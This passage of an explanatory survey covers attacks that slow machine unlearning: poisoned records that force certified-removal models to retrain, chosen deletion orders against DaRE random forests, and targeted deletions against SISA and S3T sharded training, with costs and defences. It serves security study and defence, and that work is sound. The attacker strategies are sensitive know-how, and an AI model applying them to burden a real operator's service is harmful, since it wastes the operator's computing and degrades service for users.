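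Marchant and colleagues found that retraining became moderately more frequent over the 500 deletions, which supports this explanation. They attribute the increase to the operator's model moving closer to the one the attacker had planned for, which was trained only on clean data. This may also be why the attacker did better in the long test by ignoring the model's response. When the attacker targeted the length of the weight update, the retraining frequency was 7.69% if the attacker treated the model as fixed and 5.07% if the attacker allowed for its response.

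Poisoned records made up less than 1% of the training set in the main comparisons between datasets. Marchant and colleagues write that this was always the case, but one Binary-MNIST test used 600 poisoned records, or about 5%, and the long test on the same dataset used 500, also well above 1%. An attacker would need many accounts to contribute one record in 25.

### What the extra retraining costs

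Marchant and colleagues did not time the operator's work, so any estimate of the added computing time has to rely on a figure they cite from Guo and colleagues, that retraining takes about 1,000 times as long as a fast update. If a fast update takes one unit of time, the average request takes one unit plus 1,000 units times the retrain frequency.

| Dataset, default settings | Retrain frequency, ordinary and poisoned | Cost per request, ordinary | Cost per request, poisoned |
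|---|---|---|---|
| Binary-MNIST | 0.656%, 7.69% | 7.6 | 78 |
| Sensor data | 2.37%, 9.37% | 25 | 95 |
| MNIST | 1.27%, 4.43% | 14 | 45 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.778%, 2.18% | 8.8 | 23 |

On Binary-MNIST, the attack makes each request take about ten times as much computation. Even so, retraining for every request would take about 13 times as much as unlearning under attack, at 1,000 units per request. The borrowed factor has little effect on this comparison. Guo and colleagues' own timings for separating 3s from 8s give a factor of 390. With that factor, a request would take 3.6 units without the attack and 31 with it, while retraining would take 390, still nearly 13 times as much.

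These figures assume that every request comes from the attacker. If one request in ten is hostile, the retrain frequency on Binary-MNIST is roughly 1.4% and the average computation is about 15 units, twice the normal amount. If one in 100 is hostile, the average rises by only about 9%. At the default settings, the measured attack therefore adds much less computation than in the earlier example of a company with 1% hostile requests, where the average rose sixfold because every hostile request triggered retraining by itself.

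The attack comes closer to forcing retraining every time when the operator uses less noise. With σ = 1 and λ = 0.001, the retraining frequency rises from 5.65% to 53.6%, which raises the average computation from about 58 units to 537. Unlearning then takes more than half as much computation as retraining every time.

The attacker still makes a lot of work for the operator with little effort. Making 500 poisoned images took 8.84 seconds, barely longer than making 20. The resulting 38 retrainings would take about ten minutes, at the 15.6 seconds per retraining that Guo and colleagues measured for this task. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different code and probably different machines. Getting 500 records into the training set is harder for the attacker than making them.

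### Regularisation and noise as a defence

An operator can delay retraining by raising the regularisation strength λ or the noise σ, but either change can lower accuracy. Marchant and colleagues measured this trade-off on Binary-MNIST.

| σ | λ | Accuracy without poisoning | Retrain interval, ordinary | Retrain interval, poisoned | Retrain frequency, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00001 | 96.2% | 3.58 | 0.07 | 27.4% |
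| 1 | 0.0001 | 96.8% | 5.80 | 0 | 37.8% |
| 1 | 0.001 | 95.8% | 16.4 | 0.22 | 53.6% |
| 1 | 0.01 | 92.6% | 188 | 48.4 | 1.88% |
| 10 | 0.00001 | 91.9% | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 10 | 0.0001 | 93.2% | 9.32 | 0.27 | 26.8% |
| 10 | 0.001 | 95.4% | 132 | 8.15 | 7.69% |
| 10 | 0.01 | 92.6% | 1,640 | 512 | 0.132% |

The most accurate model, with σ = 1 and λ = 0.0001, is also one of the easiest to attack. A single poisoned record forces retraining immediately. At the other extreme, with σ = 10 and λ = 0.01, the attacked operator handles 512 requests before the first retraining, nearly four times as many as an operator with the default settings handles without an attack.

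This defence works, but changing λ from its default to 0.01 lowers accuracy from 95.4% to 92.6%, which means about 60% more mistakes. A company that sorts photographs might accept that, but a hospital probably would not.

Noise reduces accuracy less when there is already enough regularisation. At λ = 0.001, raising σ from 1 to 10 lowers accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points and lengthens the ordinary interval from 16.4 to 132. This roughly eightfold growth is close to the tenfold increase in the error the noise can hide. In the long test, the same change lowers the frequency under attack from 53.6% to 7.69%. An operator who set σ based on accuracy alone might well choose the lower value and be much more exposed to the attack.

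More noise can also cause more retraining. At λ = 0.00001, raising σ from 1 to 10 lowers accuracy by more than four points, and every request triggers retraining even without an attacker. With so little regularisation, the random tilt probably moves the weights so far that the model fits many ordinary records badly, and such records need longer updates.

Marchant and colleagues also mention training on more data and adversarial training, in which the training set includes deliberately altered records so that the model learns to cope with them. They warn that such measures tend to reduce accuracy. Training on more data should be an exception, if the operator can get it.

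### How far the results carry

The experiments show that an attacker with limited knowledge can make certified removal retrain several times more often, but not that anyone can disable a real service. Marchant and colleagues did not measure financial costs or delays to users, and the simulated operator had no defence designed for this attack. They also caution that frequencies close to zero are uncertain, which affects the comparison with ordinary records at the default settings.

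The small size of the models is a bigger limitation. None of the datasets has more than 784 features or 60,000 training records, and retraining a linear model of this size takes seconds. Even with a million photographs, already processed by a neural network, Guo and colleagues needed only about two minutes to retrain a linear model. Forcing the operator of such a model to retrain it a few dozen times is a nuisance at most. The attack would matter much more for large neural networks, which take far longer to retrain, but the certified removal method it exploits doesn't cover them.

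No independent replication seems to have appeared by late 2026. *A Survey on Machine Unlearning* (2024) describes the attack and concludes that it "requires further investigation". The 2024 survey *Machine Unlearning* calls it the first poisoning attack on unlearning efficiency and cites only the original paper. The review by Liu and colleagues also relies on that paper alone. Most of what later authors write about slow-down attacks is therefore based on a single set of experiments.

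### Do newer methods keep an expensive fallback?

*Towards Certified Unlearning for Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) adds noise after the update, whereas Guo and colleagues fix it before training. The method calculates a worst-case limit on the error for a deep network, then adds enough noise to hide an error of that size. The basic procedure has no retraining step that a poisoned record could trigger. The calculation that needs the most computing uses a preset number of sampled records, so the running time should be predictable.

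The difficulty is the amount of noise. Zhang and colleagues require the model's weights, taken together, to have a length of at most C. Their limit on the distance between the updated weights and the retrained ones is

Δ = 2C(MC + λ) / (λ + λ_min)

M limits how quickly the curvature of the loss can change, λ is a regularisation term added for the update, and λ_min is the lowest curvature of the loss in any direction. In a deep network λ_min can be negative, which makes Δ larger than 2C. Any two models that satisfy the length limit are at most 2C apart, so the formula allows for more error than the operator would risk by leaving the model unchanged.

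For ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001, the standard deviation of the noise in each weight must be about 4.3 times Δ, which is more than eight times the permitted length of the entire weight vector. A model with that much noise would be useless. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that values of ε below 1 can be hard to achieve for deep networks. An operator could accept a much weaker guarantee or try to calculate a tighter limit from the data. A tighter limit would require the operator to ensure that unusual records couldn't trigger heavy computation again.

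A newer method for linear models does have such a path. In *Error Accumulation in Second-Order Sequential Machine Unlearning*, Shang, Zou and colleagues (2026) show that one to three Newton steps per deletion are normally enough. The number depends on how strict the guarantee is, for example whether the operator may keep an unpublished copy of the model between deletions. After each step, the operator checks the remaining gradient. If it is still too large after the permitted number of steps, a procedure called Recover continues to optimise the model on the remaining data until the gradient is small enough.

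Shang and colleagues prove that the permitted steps are enough for a "good data class", which includes nearly all datasets drawn at random under their assumptions. Poisoned records are not drawn at random, so an attacker might be able to create a dataset outside this class and make Recover run often. The number of calculations within each Newton step can also vary with the data, because the operator refines an approximate solution for the step until it is accurate enough.

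Even so, this method looks harder to exploit than the one Marchant and colleagues attacked. The operator checks the actual gradient, so an attacker would have to make the update inaccurate, and inflating a cautious bound wouldn't be enough. Every deletion also ends with the error back within the limit, so errors don't accumulate from one deletion to the next. Recover starts from the current model, which should usually take less work than training from the beginning. Nobody seems to have tested whether poisoned records can force Recover to run.

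Other research aims to keep unlearning accurate over long series of requests. *Counterfactual Certification for Sequential Unlearning with Long-Run Performance Guarantees* (2026) proves an upper limit on the loss of model quality, and this limit levels off as requests accumulate, which would reduce the need for periodic retraining. In tests on handwritten characters grouped by writer, the privacy guarantee held for independent requests, but the results suggest that it may fail for dependent requests that the operator certifies separately. An attacker's requests are likely to be coordinated, so a method of this kind could be safe from extra retraining but still fail to guarantee privacy.

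Speed-ups that rely on similarities between records raise a related problem. In *Correlation-Guided Fast Machine Unlearning via Hessian Analysis*, Thakur, Gupta and colleagues (2026) run a standard update for the first record, then rescale and reuse it for later records with similar features. On a California house-price dataset, full retraining took 29.02 seconds, a standard update took 169.54 milliseconds and the shortcut took 2.07 milliseconds.

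The shortcut becomes less reliable with repeated use. In a test with logistic regression on MNIST, a score for how closely it matched the standard update fell from 96% for five deletions to 59% for 50. An operator would therefore want to return to the standard update when the shortcut is too inaccurate. Thakur and colleagues leave a rule for switching between the two and tests against attackers to future work. For now, they assume that nobody submits features crafted to resemble another record's.

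That assumption excludes the kind of attacker Marchant and colleagues studied. If an operator added a switching rule, an attacker could submit records that resemble no earlier ones and force the standard update each time, which takes 82 times as long as the shortcut. The standard update would still be about 170 times faster than retraining. An attacker could also make a record look similar to one the operator has already deleted. The operator would then use the shortcut where it doesn't fit, and the record's influence might remain in the model.

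## Random forests: raising the cost by choosing which records to delete

An attacker who can't alter any records may still be able to slow unlearning by choosing which genuine records to delete. Brophy and Lowd (2021), in *Machine Unlearning for Random Forests*, measured this effect on random forests, a common type of model for data in tables. They designed a forest called DaRE ("data removal-enabled") that supports exact unlearning, then compared deletions in random order with deletions chosen to cause a lot of retraining.

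A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each node of a tree splits its records into two groups by comparing one feature with a threshold, for example by checking whether a customer is over 40. The top node, the root, holds all the training records, and each lower node holds the records that the splits above send to it. Splitting stops at the leaves, which give the predictions.

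Training normally picks the split that separates the labels best. A common score is the Gini index, which measures how mixed the labels are after the split, so lower is better. If a share p of a group has one of two labels, the group scores 1 − p² − (1 − p)². The index is the average of the scores of the two groups the split creates, weighted by their size.

At each node, a DaRE tree stores the number of records with each label, in total and on either side of every candidate split. To delete a record, the operator follows its path from the root towards a leaf. At each node on the path, the operator subtracts the record from the counts and uses them to rescore the splits, without going through the data again. If another split now scores better than the current one, the operator retrains everything below that node on the records that remain there. Otherwise, the operator moves on to the next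 node.

A numerical feature can have thousands of possible thresholds, so the algorithm tests only a random sample of them at each node. Brophy and Lowd found that 5 to 25 per feature were enough for accurate predictions. They sample only thresholds that lie between neighbouring values with opposite labels. If a deletion breaks this condition, the operator has to sort the node's records and draw a new threshold. The stored counts also take up memory, and a DaRE forest and its data together needed 6 to 26 times as much as an ordinary forest.

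### When a deletion changes the best split

Suppose a node holds 20 customers, 10 of whom bought a product. The tree can split them by whether they own a home or by whether they subscribe to a newsletter. Seven of the 8 homeowners bought the product, as did 3 of the 12 other customers. Eight of the 10 subscribers bought it, as did 2 of the 10 non-subscribers. The homeownership split scores slightly better, so the tree uses it.

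| Record deleted | Gini index, home split | Gini index, newsletter split | Best split |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.313 | 0.320 | Home |
| A buyer who owns a home and subscribes | 0.327 | 0.332 | Home |
| A buyer who owns a home but doesn't subscribe | 0.327 | 0.262 | Newsletter |

Deleting the first buyer makes both splits slightly worse but doesn't change which one is better, so the operator only updates some counts. The second buyer was an exception to the newsletter split, so deleting that record makes the newsletter split the better one, and the operator has to retrain everything below the node.

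Retraining below a changed split takes little compute when 19 records remain, but far more near the root. The time grows with the number of records at the node multiplied by the number of layers below it. In a tree with a million records and 20 layers, a changed split at the root means processing a million records through 20 layers. If every split divides the records evenly, a node ten layers down holds about 1,000 records with ten layers below it, so retraining there takes about 2,000 times less work. If the root split changes in every tree, deletion is no faster than full retraining.

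Deleting a single record rarely changes a split near the root. If the node in the example held 20,000 customers in the same proportions, changing the split would take about 120 deletions of the second kind.

### Random splits near the top

Brophy and Lowd also tested a version with random splits in the top layers. For each split, the operator picks a random feature, then a random threshold between that feature's lowest and highest values. Since the split doesn't depend on a score, a deletion can't make another split better. The operator retrains the node only if one side becomes empty. Lower layers still use the best-scoring split, and Brophy and Lowd call a forest that uses the best-scoring split in every layer "greedy".

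Too many random splits make the model less accurate. On Higgs, a dataset of 11 million simulated particle collisions, a forest of entirely random splits was right 60.8% of the time, compared with 74.4% for the greedy forest. Brophy and Lowd therefore added random layers one at a time until validation performance fell by more than a set tolerance, between 0.1% and 1%. On a bank's marketing data, making the top ten layers random raised test error by only about 0.35 percentage points.

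### The worst-of-1000 test

The researchers used 13 real datasets and one synthetic one, with between about 15,000 and 11 million records. In the random order, every remaining record was equally likely to be deleted next. In the worst-of-1000 order, a simulated attacker drew 1,000 records at random before each deletion and deleted the one that would cause the most retraining, measured by adding up the records in the nodes that the operator would have to retrain across all the trees.

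The speed-up is the number of records the operator can delete in the time one full retraining takes. The table gives the geometric mean across the 14 datasets, with the lowest and highest values in brackets. The geometric mean limits the influence of a few very large values.

| Version of the forest | Speed-up, random order | Speed-up, worst-of-1000 |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 257 (6–12,232) | 52 (5–626) |
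| Random top layers, 0.1% tolerance | 366 (10–9,735) | 79 (8–1,106) |
| Random top layers, 0.25% tolerance | 494 (13–17,044) | 102 (8–961) |
| Random top layers, 0.5% tolerance | 681 (68–22,011) | 139 (33–950) |
| Random top layers, 1% tolerance | 1,272 (145–35,856) | 263 (47–1,476) |

Choosing the records made deletion about five times slower on average in every version. Brophy and Lowd write that the speed-up was often an order of magnitude smaller, which fits individual datasets better than the averages. When they repeated the tests with entropy, another score for splits, choosing the records cut the greedy forest's average speed-up more than ninefold, from 715 to 76.

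The speed-up fell particularly sharply on Higgs, where deletion had been among the fastest. Full retraining took 1.3 hours, and a forest with three random top layers needed an average of 0.283 seconds per deletion in random order. In the worst-of-1000 order, the speed-up at that tolerance was at most 961 on any dataset, so a deletion on Higgs must have taken about five seconds or more.

With random top layers and a 1% tolerance, the forest under attack deleted records as fast on average as the greedy forest without an attacker. The attack still slows deletion about fivefold, so the random layers don't reduce its relative effect. The bank marketing results suggest why, since most of the extra retraining took place deeper in the trees, where nodes hold fewer records and each record has more influence on the best split.

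Even under attack, unlearning in the greedy forest was on average 52 times faster than retraining. By comparison, certified removal on Binary-MNIST was only about 13 times faster than retraining when the training data contained poisoned records. The greedy forest's average computation per request rises by about 39% if one request in ten is hostile, and by about 4% if one in 100 is.

### Could a real attacker choose this well?

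The simulated attacker could delete any record in the training set, but a real requester can normally delete only their own. Someone who owns 50 records and deletes all of them probably gains little from choosing the order, because they delete the records that take little compute to remove as well as those that take a lot. To match the simulated attacker, they would need to own many more records than they delete, or recruit the owners of records that take a lot of compute to remove.

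They would also have to know which records take a lot of computation to delete. The simulated attacker could calculate the exact amount for each candidate, which requires access to the trees and their stored counts. An outsider could train a forest on similar data and look for such records there, but that forest's random features and thresholds would differ from those in the operator's forest. Brophy and Lowd didn't test such an attacker.

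Honest requests may not arrive in random order either. Mercuri and colleagues note that people may be more likely to request deletion after learning what a model decided about them. If a bank's model rejects a group of similar applicants and many of them ask for deletion, their requests could all make the same splits more likely to change. The random-order results may therefore somewhat understate the computing cost, even without an attacker.

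In other ways, the test may understate the danger. The attacker chose from only a thousand of the 8.8 million training records in Higgs, so it probably missed those that take the most computation to delete. The ranking also counts only retrained nodes, so it seems to ignore the work of sorting a node's records to replace a threshold.

The simulated attacker didn't plan ahead either. In the example with 20,000 customers, the first hundred or so deletions would cause no retraining at that node, so an attacker who looks only one step ahead would see no reason to make them. A patient attacker could make them anyway until the two splits were almost tied, then alternate between deleting exceptions to one and exceptions to the other, changing the best split again and again. This would work only in trees where those two splits were the leading candidates, so the many random choices in a forest provide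 some protection.

### Extreme values and random splits

The rule for random splits has a weakness that tests on genuine records might not reveal. Suppose a feature runs from 0 to 100, except for one record with a value of 1,000. A threshold drawn at random between 0 and 1,000 has a 90% chance of landing above 100, which leaves the extreme record alone on one side. Deleting that record empties its side, so the operator has to retrain the node, or the whole tree if the node is the root.

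An extreme value in one feature affects only the trees that use that feature near the top. A poisoned record with extreme values in every numerical feature could force the operator to retrain most of the forest. An attacker with several such records, each ten times as extreme as the last, could force this repeatedly by deleting them in order from most to least extreme. Capping feature values before training would remove most of the attacker's advantage, as would drawing thresholds from the values of randomly chosen records.

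### Later work on trees

Later papers that repeat the worst-of-1000 test are hard to find. *DynFrs* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) reports that its random forest method deletes single records 22 to 523 times faster than DaRE, but it doesn't test a hostile deletion order.

Their design limits how much work one deletion request can cause, whichever record the attacker chooses, because each record goes into only a fraction of the trees, typically 10% or 20%. At 10%, even a deletion that forces the operator to rebuild every tree containing the record takes about a tenth of the work of retraining the forest.

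DynFrs also postpones work by marking a node when a deletion changes its split, then rebuilding the part of the tree below it only as predictions require. In a single-threaded test on Higgs with a mix of requests, deletions took 0.44 milliseconds on average and 0.39 seconds at most. Predictions took 3.7 milliseconds on average and 1.9 seconds at most. An attacker who chose deletions that change large nodes might therefore add more time to other users' predictions than to the deletions themselves.

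Wang and colleagues also describe HedgeCut, an earlier method that prepares alternative subtrees for splits that a few deletions could change. It supports removing only about 0.1% of the training data, or 32 records in a census dataset with 32,561 training records. A requester with a few dozen records could therefore reach that limit without choosing them carefully.

An operator can also reduce retraining by keeping a split that is no longer quite the best. *Online Gradient Boosting Decision Tree* (2025) does this for boosted trees, which are built one after another, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. In *Fully-Dynamic Decision Trees*, Bressan, Damay and Sozio (2022) prove that if every split in a single tree may be slightly worse than the best, the operator needs to rebuild a node only after a fixed share of its records has changed. This limits the average work per request for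 any sequence of additions and deletions, including one chosen by an attacker.

A single request can still trigger a rebuild of the whole tree. The algorithm in *Fully-Dynamic Approximate Decision Trees With Worst-Case Update Time Guarantees* (Bressan and Sozio, 2023) prevents this by limiting the work for each request. For n records, d features and a tolerance of ε on the Gini index, the limit is proportional to d(log n)⁴/ε³. With a million records and ε = 0.1, that is roughly 160 million steps per feature, ignoring constants, compared with about 400 million for rebuilding a tree with 20 layers. The limit is therefore far below the work of a full rebuild only for much bigger datasets or looser tolerances.

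The tolerance also makes unlearning inexact. In the example with 20 customers, deleting the second buyer makes the home split worse than the newsletter split by 0.065. With a tolerance of 0.1, the operator could keep the home split and avoid retraining. But full retraining would have chosen the newsletter split, so the tree would still show the influence of the deleted record.

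## Sharded training: how much a chosen set of deletions can cost

Sharded training limits how much of a model one record can affect, and it works for almost any kind of model. The best-known version is SISA ("sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated") training, which supports exact unlearning. It comes from the 2019 paper *Machine Unlearning* (not the later survey with the same title).

If the operator trains for a fixed number of passes over the data, retraining time under SISA depends on the deleted record's position in the training order, not on its contents. An attacker therefore can't increase retraining time by altering a record, unless the alteration affects where the operator places it. The attacker can still increase retraining time by choosing which records to delete.

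### Shards, slices and checkpoints

The operator divides the training records at random into S shards of equal size and trains a sub-model on each one independently. To classify a new item, the operator runs it through every sub-model and takes a majority vote. To delete a record, the operator retrains only the sub-model whose shard contained it. With 20 shards, that takes about a twentieth of the computation of full retraining.

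Slices reduce the work further. The operator divides each shard into R slices and trains the sub-model in R steps. The first step uses slice 1, the second uses slices 1 and 2, and so on until the last step uses the whole shard. After each step, the operator saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the sub-model's parameters. To delete a record from slice 3, the operator goes back to the checkpoint saved after slice 2 and repeats the later steps without the record.

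The need for accuracy limits the number of shards, because each added shard leaves less data for each sub-model to learn from. On simple tasks, using more than 20 shards lowered accuracy by over five percentage points. Slicing didn't lower accuracy as long as the total training time stayed the same, but its checkpoints take up disk space.

*Machine Unlearning* reports speed-ups for 20 shards with 50 slices each, comparing a batch of random deletions handled together with one full retraining for the whole batch. The speed-up was 4.63 times for 8 requests on Purchase, a dataset of shopping records, and 2.45 times for 18 requests on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points in both cases.

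On ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 categories, the speed-up for 39 requests was only 1.36 times. The share of images whose correct label was among the model's top five guesses fell by 19.45 percentage points. On a smaller version of ImageNet with 4 requests, the speed-up was 8.01 times. The speed-ups are based on the number of records the operator has to process again, which the researchers found to be proportional to training time.

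The paper calls random requests the "worst-case setting", meaning that the operator knows nothing in advance about who will ask for deletion. A requester who chooses which records to delete can force more retraining than random requests do. The figures below for chosen deletions are calculations based on how SISA works, not results from a published attack.

### Spreading deletions across the shards

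Suppose the operator collects K requests, each for one record, and handles them together. A random request misses any given shard with probability 1 − 1/S, so all K requests miss it with probability (1 − 1/S)^K. The average number of shards that need retraining is therefore

S × (1 − (1 − 1/S)^K)

Random deletion requests often fall in the same shard, which the operator retrains only once. An attacker who knows which shard each record is in can avoid these overlaps and force the operator to retrain min(K, S) shards, where K is the number of requests and S is the number of shards.

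| Deletions in one batch | Shards hit at random, of 20 | Shards hit by choice, of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 10 | 8.0 | 10 |
| 20 | 12.8 | 20 |
| 40 | 17.4 | 20 |
| 60 | 19.1 | 20 |

Choosing which shards to hit helps an attacker most when there are as many deletion requests as shards. Even then, it raises the number of sub-models to retrain by only about 56% compared with random deletions. With three times as many requests as shards, random deletions already hit about 95% of the shards, which explains why sharding stops saving time at around that point.

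The attacker may not need to know anything about the shards. If the operator scatters each user's records at random, one account with 60 records has data in about 19 of the 20 shards. If its owner asks to delete all 60 in a single request, the operator must retrain nearly the whole model. An honest user who closes a busy account would have the same effect.

Sixty records is also far more than people would ordinarily ask to delete. *Machine Unlearning* cites research at Google to estimate that deletion requests cover about one in a million records, which is less than one record in a dataset the size of SVHN (about 600,000 images).

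If the operator handles requests one at a time, an attacker gains nothing by spreading them across sub-models, because each single-record deletion retrains one sub-model wherever the record is. Twenty such requests therefore take at most about as much computation as one full retraining, and 60 take at most about as much as three.

### Aiming at the first slice

A deletion from an early slice takes more work because the operator has to repeat more steps. Later steps take longer because they cover more data. If every step makes the same number of passes over its data, the steps for four slices take 1, 2, 3 and 4 units of work, or 10 in total.

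| Slice containing the deleted record | Steps repeated | Share of the shard's training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 100% |
| 2 | 2, 3, 4 | 90% |
| 3 | 3, 4 | 70% |
| 4 | 4 | 40% |

For a random record in a shard with R slices, *Machine Unlearning* gives the average share of the shard's training that must be redone as 2/3 + 1/(3R), which is 75% for 4 slices and about 67% for 50. A deletion from the first slice always requires 100%. Slicing saves at most a third of the work on average, so an attacker who targets first slices can raise the work to at most 1.5 times the average, however many slices there are.

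An attacker can combine the two choices by deleting one first-slice record from each shard. The next table shows the calculated speed-up that would remain for each of the three cases above, and for random requests as a check on the arithmetic.

| Dataset and requests | Reported speed-up, random | Calculated speed-up, random | Calculated speed-up, chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase, 8 | 4.63 | 4.2 | 2.5 |
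| SVHN, 18 | 2.45 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| ImageNet, 39 | 1.36 | 1.4 | 1.0 |

With 20 shards, deleting 20 well-chosen records would be enough to remove the whole saving. But choosing the records at most roughly doubles the work compared with the same number of random deletions. The increase was much larger in the random forest tests, where choosing the worst of 1,000 records slowed deletion about fivefold. In SISA, deleting one record never requires retraining more than one sub-model, so the difference between a typical deletion and the worst one is small. The number of records a requester can delete is a greater danger than how well they choose them.

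### Timings when every shard needs an update

A 2025 experiment supports the calculation that updating every shard removes the saving. *How to Protect Models against Adversarial Unlearning?* tested SISA with three shards of five slices on MNIST, CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) and AFHQ (animal faces). The researchers deleted 5% to 30% of the training records at random and assumed that every shard had to be updated. On MNIST, unlearning took nearly as long as full retraining.

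They call this assumption pessimistic and expect the real running time to be lower in general. That is true of small requests, but not of the requests in this test. Even 5% of the smallest dataset is several hundred images, and that many random deletions would almost certainly hit the first slice of all three shards.

Training the original SISA models took 147 seconds on MNIST and 1,745 on CIFAR-10, compared with 167 and 1,782 for ordinary models. Retraining every shard therefore loses the time SISA would have saved, but takes no longer than retraining an ordinary model. The fully retrained model stayed almost as accurate with 30% of the data gone, while the SISA model became steadily less accurate as deletions left each sub-model with fewer records.

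### Deciding where records go

An operator can reduce the damage by controlling where records go. For example, it can keep all of a user's records in one shard, as *Machine Unlearning* assumes for simplicity. The account with 60 records could then force the operator to retrain one sub-model instead of 19. Keeping the records in one slice also helps. If ten records are scattered across the 50 slices of a shard, deleting them takes more than 98% of the shard's training on average, because at least one is likely to be near the start. If all ten are in one randomly chosen slice, the average is 67%.

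Grouping each user's records in one shard makes large accounts harmless but does little against many small ones. An attacker with 60 fake accounts, each holding one record, can still reach about 19 shards if the operator handles the requests together. Grouping can also hurt accuracy. If one user supplies most of the examples of a category, the other sub-models will have few to learn from.

The operator can also hide which shard and slice each record is in. An attacker who can't see the assignment has to delete records at random, and needs an average of 72 deletions to hit all 20 shards instead of 20. But hiding the assignment won't stop an attacker who has that many records, and about 60 deletions are enough to hit nearly all the shards.

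The assignment must also be hard to predict. If slices follow the order in which users joined, the earliest accounts are in the first slices. If the operator chooses a shard by applying a published hash function to the record, an attacker can change a few pixels at a time until the record is assigned to the desired shard. Crosby and Wallach's hash-table attack exploited the same kind of predictability. A random draw that the operator keeps secret avoids both problems.

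A third option is to predict which users will ask for deletion and put their records in the last slice, so that each deletion repeats only the final training step. With 50 slices, that step is about 4% of the shard's training. An attacker can get around this by looking unlikely to delete anything. For example, if new accounts go in the last slice, the attacker can open accounts early and wait until the operator next retrains the whole model and moves them to an earlier slice.

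*Machine Unlearning* tests a similar idea with shards. The operator sorts users by how likely they are to request deletion, then fills each shard to the same expected number of requests. In a simulation with three countries, users in one country were ten times as likely to request deletion as users in another. The method created 19 shards and needed less retraining on average than random assignment, but accuracy fell from 95.7% to 94.4%.

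The simulation's numbers imply that a shard of users from the low-risk country holds about 11% of all records, while one from the high-risk country holds about 1%. Each deletion by an attacker who registers in the low-risk country would therefore cause about ten times as much retraining as one from the high-risk country. The researchers also warn of a fairness problem. If the likely requesters are people whom the model treats badly, grouping them in a few small shards could make its predictions about them worse.

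### Requests that respond to the published model

SISA's guarantee of exact unlearning assumes that people choose what to delete without regard to the published model. That assumption can fail without malice. For example, if security researchers show that a model exposes a group of people, many of them may ask for deletion. Requests that depend on what the operator has published are called adaptive.

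*Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (Gupta, Jung and colleagues, 2021) shows how such requests break the guarantee. In its example, every record in the dataset appears twice, and three sub-models can only look up the records they trained on. The majority vote is right when the two copies are in different shards, which happens for about two thirds of the records. An attacker then requests deletion of every record that the system gets right. SISA keeps the old shards, so each remaining pair lies together in one shard and the system gets all of them wrong. Full retraining would draw new shards and get about two thirds of the remaining records right, so the two procedures don't produce the same distribution of models.

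Gupta and colleagues also tested an attack on real image data, using two or six shards and publishing the sub-models. Neural networks tend to be overconfident about records from their own training data. The attacker therefore guessed that each record had been used to train the sub-model most confident about its correct label, and deleted the records that seemed to be in the first half of the shards. The sub-models for those shards then tended to be less accurate than the others, whereas full retraining would not have made either half more accurate on average.

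This attack breaks the deletion guarantee but not the limit on computing cost. In a single batch, deletions aimed at half the shards would save work, because the operator could leave the other half alone. But the experiment shows that hiding the assignment may not be enough to prevent attacks on computing cost when the sub-models are public, because an attacker could use the same guesses to spread deletions evenly across the shards. In the experiment, adding a modest amount of noise during training stopped the attack and lowered accuracy only slightly.

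The defence that Gupta and colleagues prove to work changes how much retraining a deletion can require. It builds each shard independently, so a record is in one shard on average but may be in several or in none. With 20 shards and a million records, the most widely copied record would be in about eight shards by chance, and deleting it would mean retraining about eight sub-models. An attacker would have to find that record, which is difficult because the operator adds noise to the published predictions to conceal how the shards were drawn.

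Each noisy prediction still reveals a little, so the operator sets a total privacy budget ε and retrains the whole system when predictions have used it up. If each prediction uses ε′ and the guarantee may fail with a small probability δ, the number of predictions allowed before full retraining is

ε² / (8 ε′² ln(1/δ))

For ε = 0.5, ε′ = 0.001 and δ = one in a million, that is about 2,260 predictions. The defence against adaptive deletions could therefore give anyone who can query the model a new way to force full retraining, without contributing or deleting a record. The operator could halve ε′ to allow four times as many predictions, but each would be noisier. Gupta and colleagues admit that their theorems don't give useful guarantees in most realistic settings, so few operators are likely to run the system in this form.

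### Postponing retraining with S3T

Retraining even one sub-model can interrupt a service. *Towards Scalable Exact Machine Unlearning Using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Choromanski and colleagues, 2024) introduces Sequence-aware Sharded Sliced Training (S3T), which is designed to postpone retraining. S3T is meant for operators who fine-tune a large pretrained model (train it further) on private data, and it can delete only the fine-tuning data.

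S3T leaves the pretrained parameters fixed and adds a small set of new ones to the model's layers. The operator uses each slice of data to train the new parameters in different layers, building on those already trained on earlier slices. To delete a record from slice 3, the operator switches off the new parameters trained from slice 3 onwards and keeps using the rest. The model becomes less accurate because it relies on fewer slices of data, but the operator doesn't have to retrain anything.

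A deletion from slice 1 would switch off every addition, so the operator trains several versions for each shard, each with the slices in a different order. For four slices, the orders might be 1-2-3-4, 4-1-2-3, 3-4-1-2 and 2-3-4-1. After a deletion from slice 1, the version trained as 2-3-4-1 still has three usable slices. The operator switches to whichever version has the most usable slices.

Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues measure the benefit by the deletion rate, which is the average number of requests the system can handle before it needs retraining from scratch. They assume that this happens when deletions have hit the first slice of every order in every shard. For random requests, S shards, R slices per shard and B orders, the deletion rate is at most about

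S × R × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(S × min(B, R)))

Setting B = 1 gives the rate for SISA if the operator also postpones retraining by reverting to old checkpoints. Using more than R orders doesn't raise the rate, because with R orders every slice already comes first in one of them.

The proof also shows that an attacker who chooses which records to delete needs only one from each first slice, which is S records for SISA and S × min(B, R) for S3T. The next table applies both calculations to 5 shards with 32 slices each.

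| System | Random requests before retraining | Chosen requests before retraining |
|---|---|---|
| SISA with old checkpoints | 365 | 5 |
| S3T, 8 orders | 685 | 40 |
| S3T, 32 orders | 905 | 160 |

Postponing retraining makes the choice of records matter much more. When the operator of a SISA system retrains after each request, aiming at first slices increases the computation by at most 1.5 times. When the operator waits, an attacker who knows which slice each record is in can force retraining 73 times sooner than random requests would. S3T reduces this advantage to 17 times with 8 orders and to less than 6 times with 32. An attacker who doesn't know the slices has no advantage over random requests, so keeping the assignment secret protects this system much better than it protects ordinary SISA.

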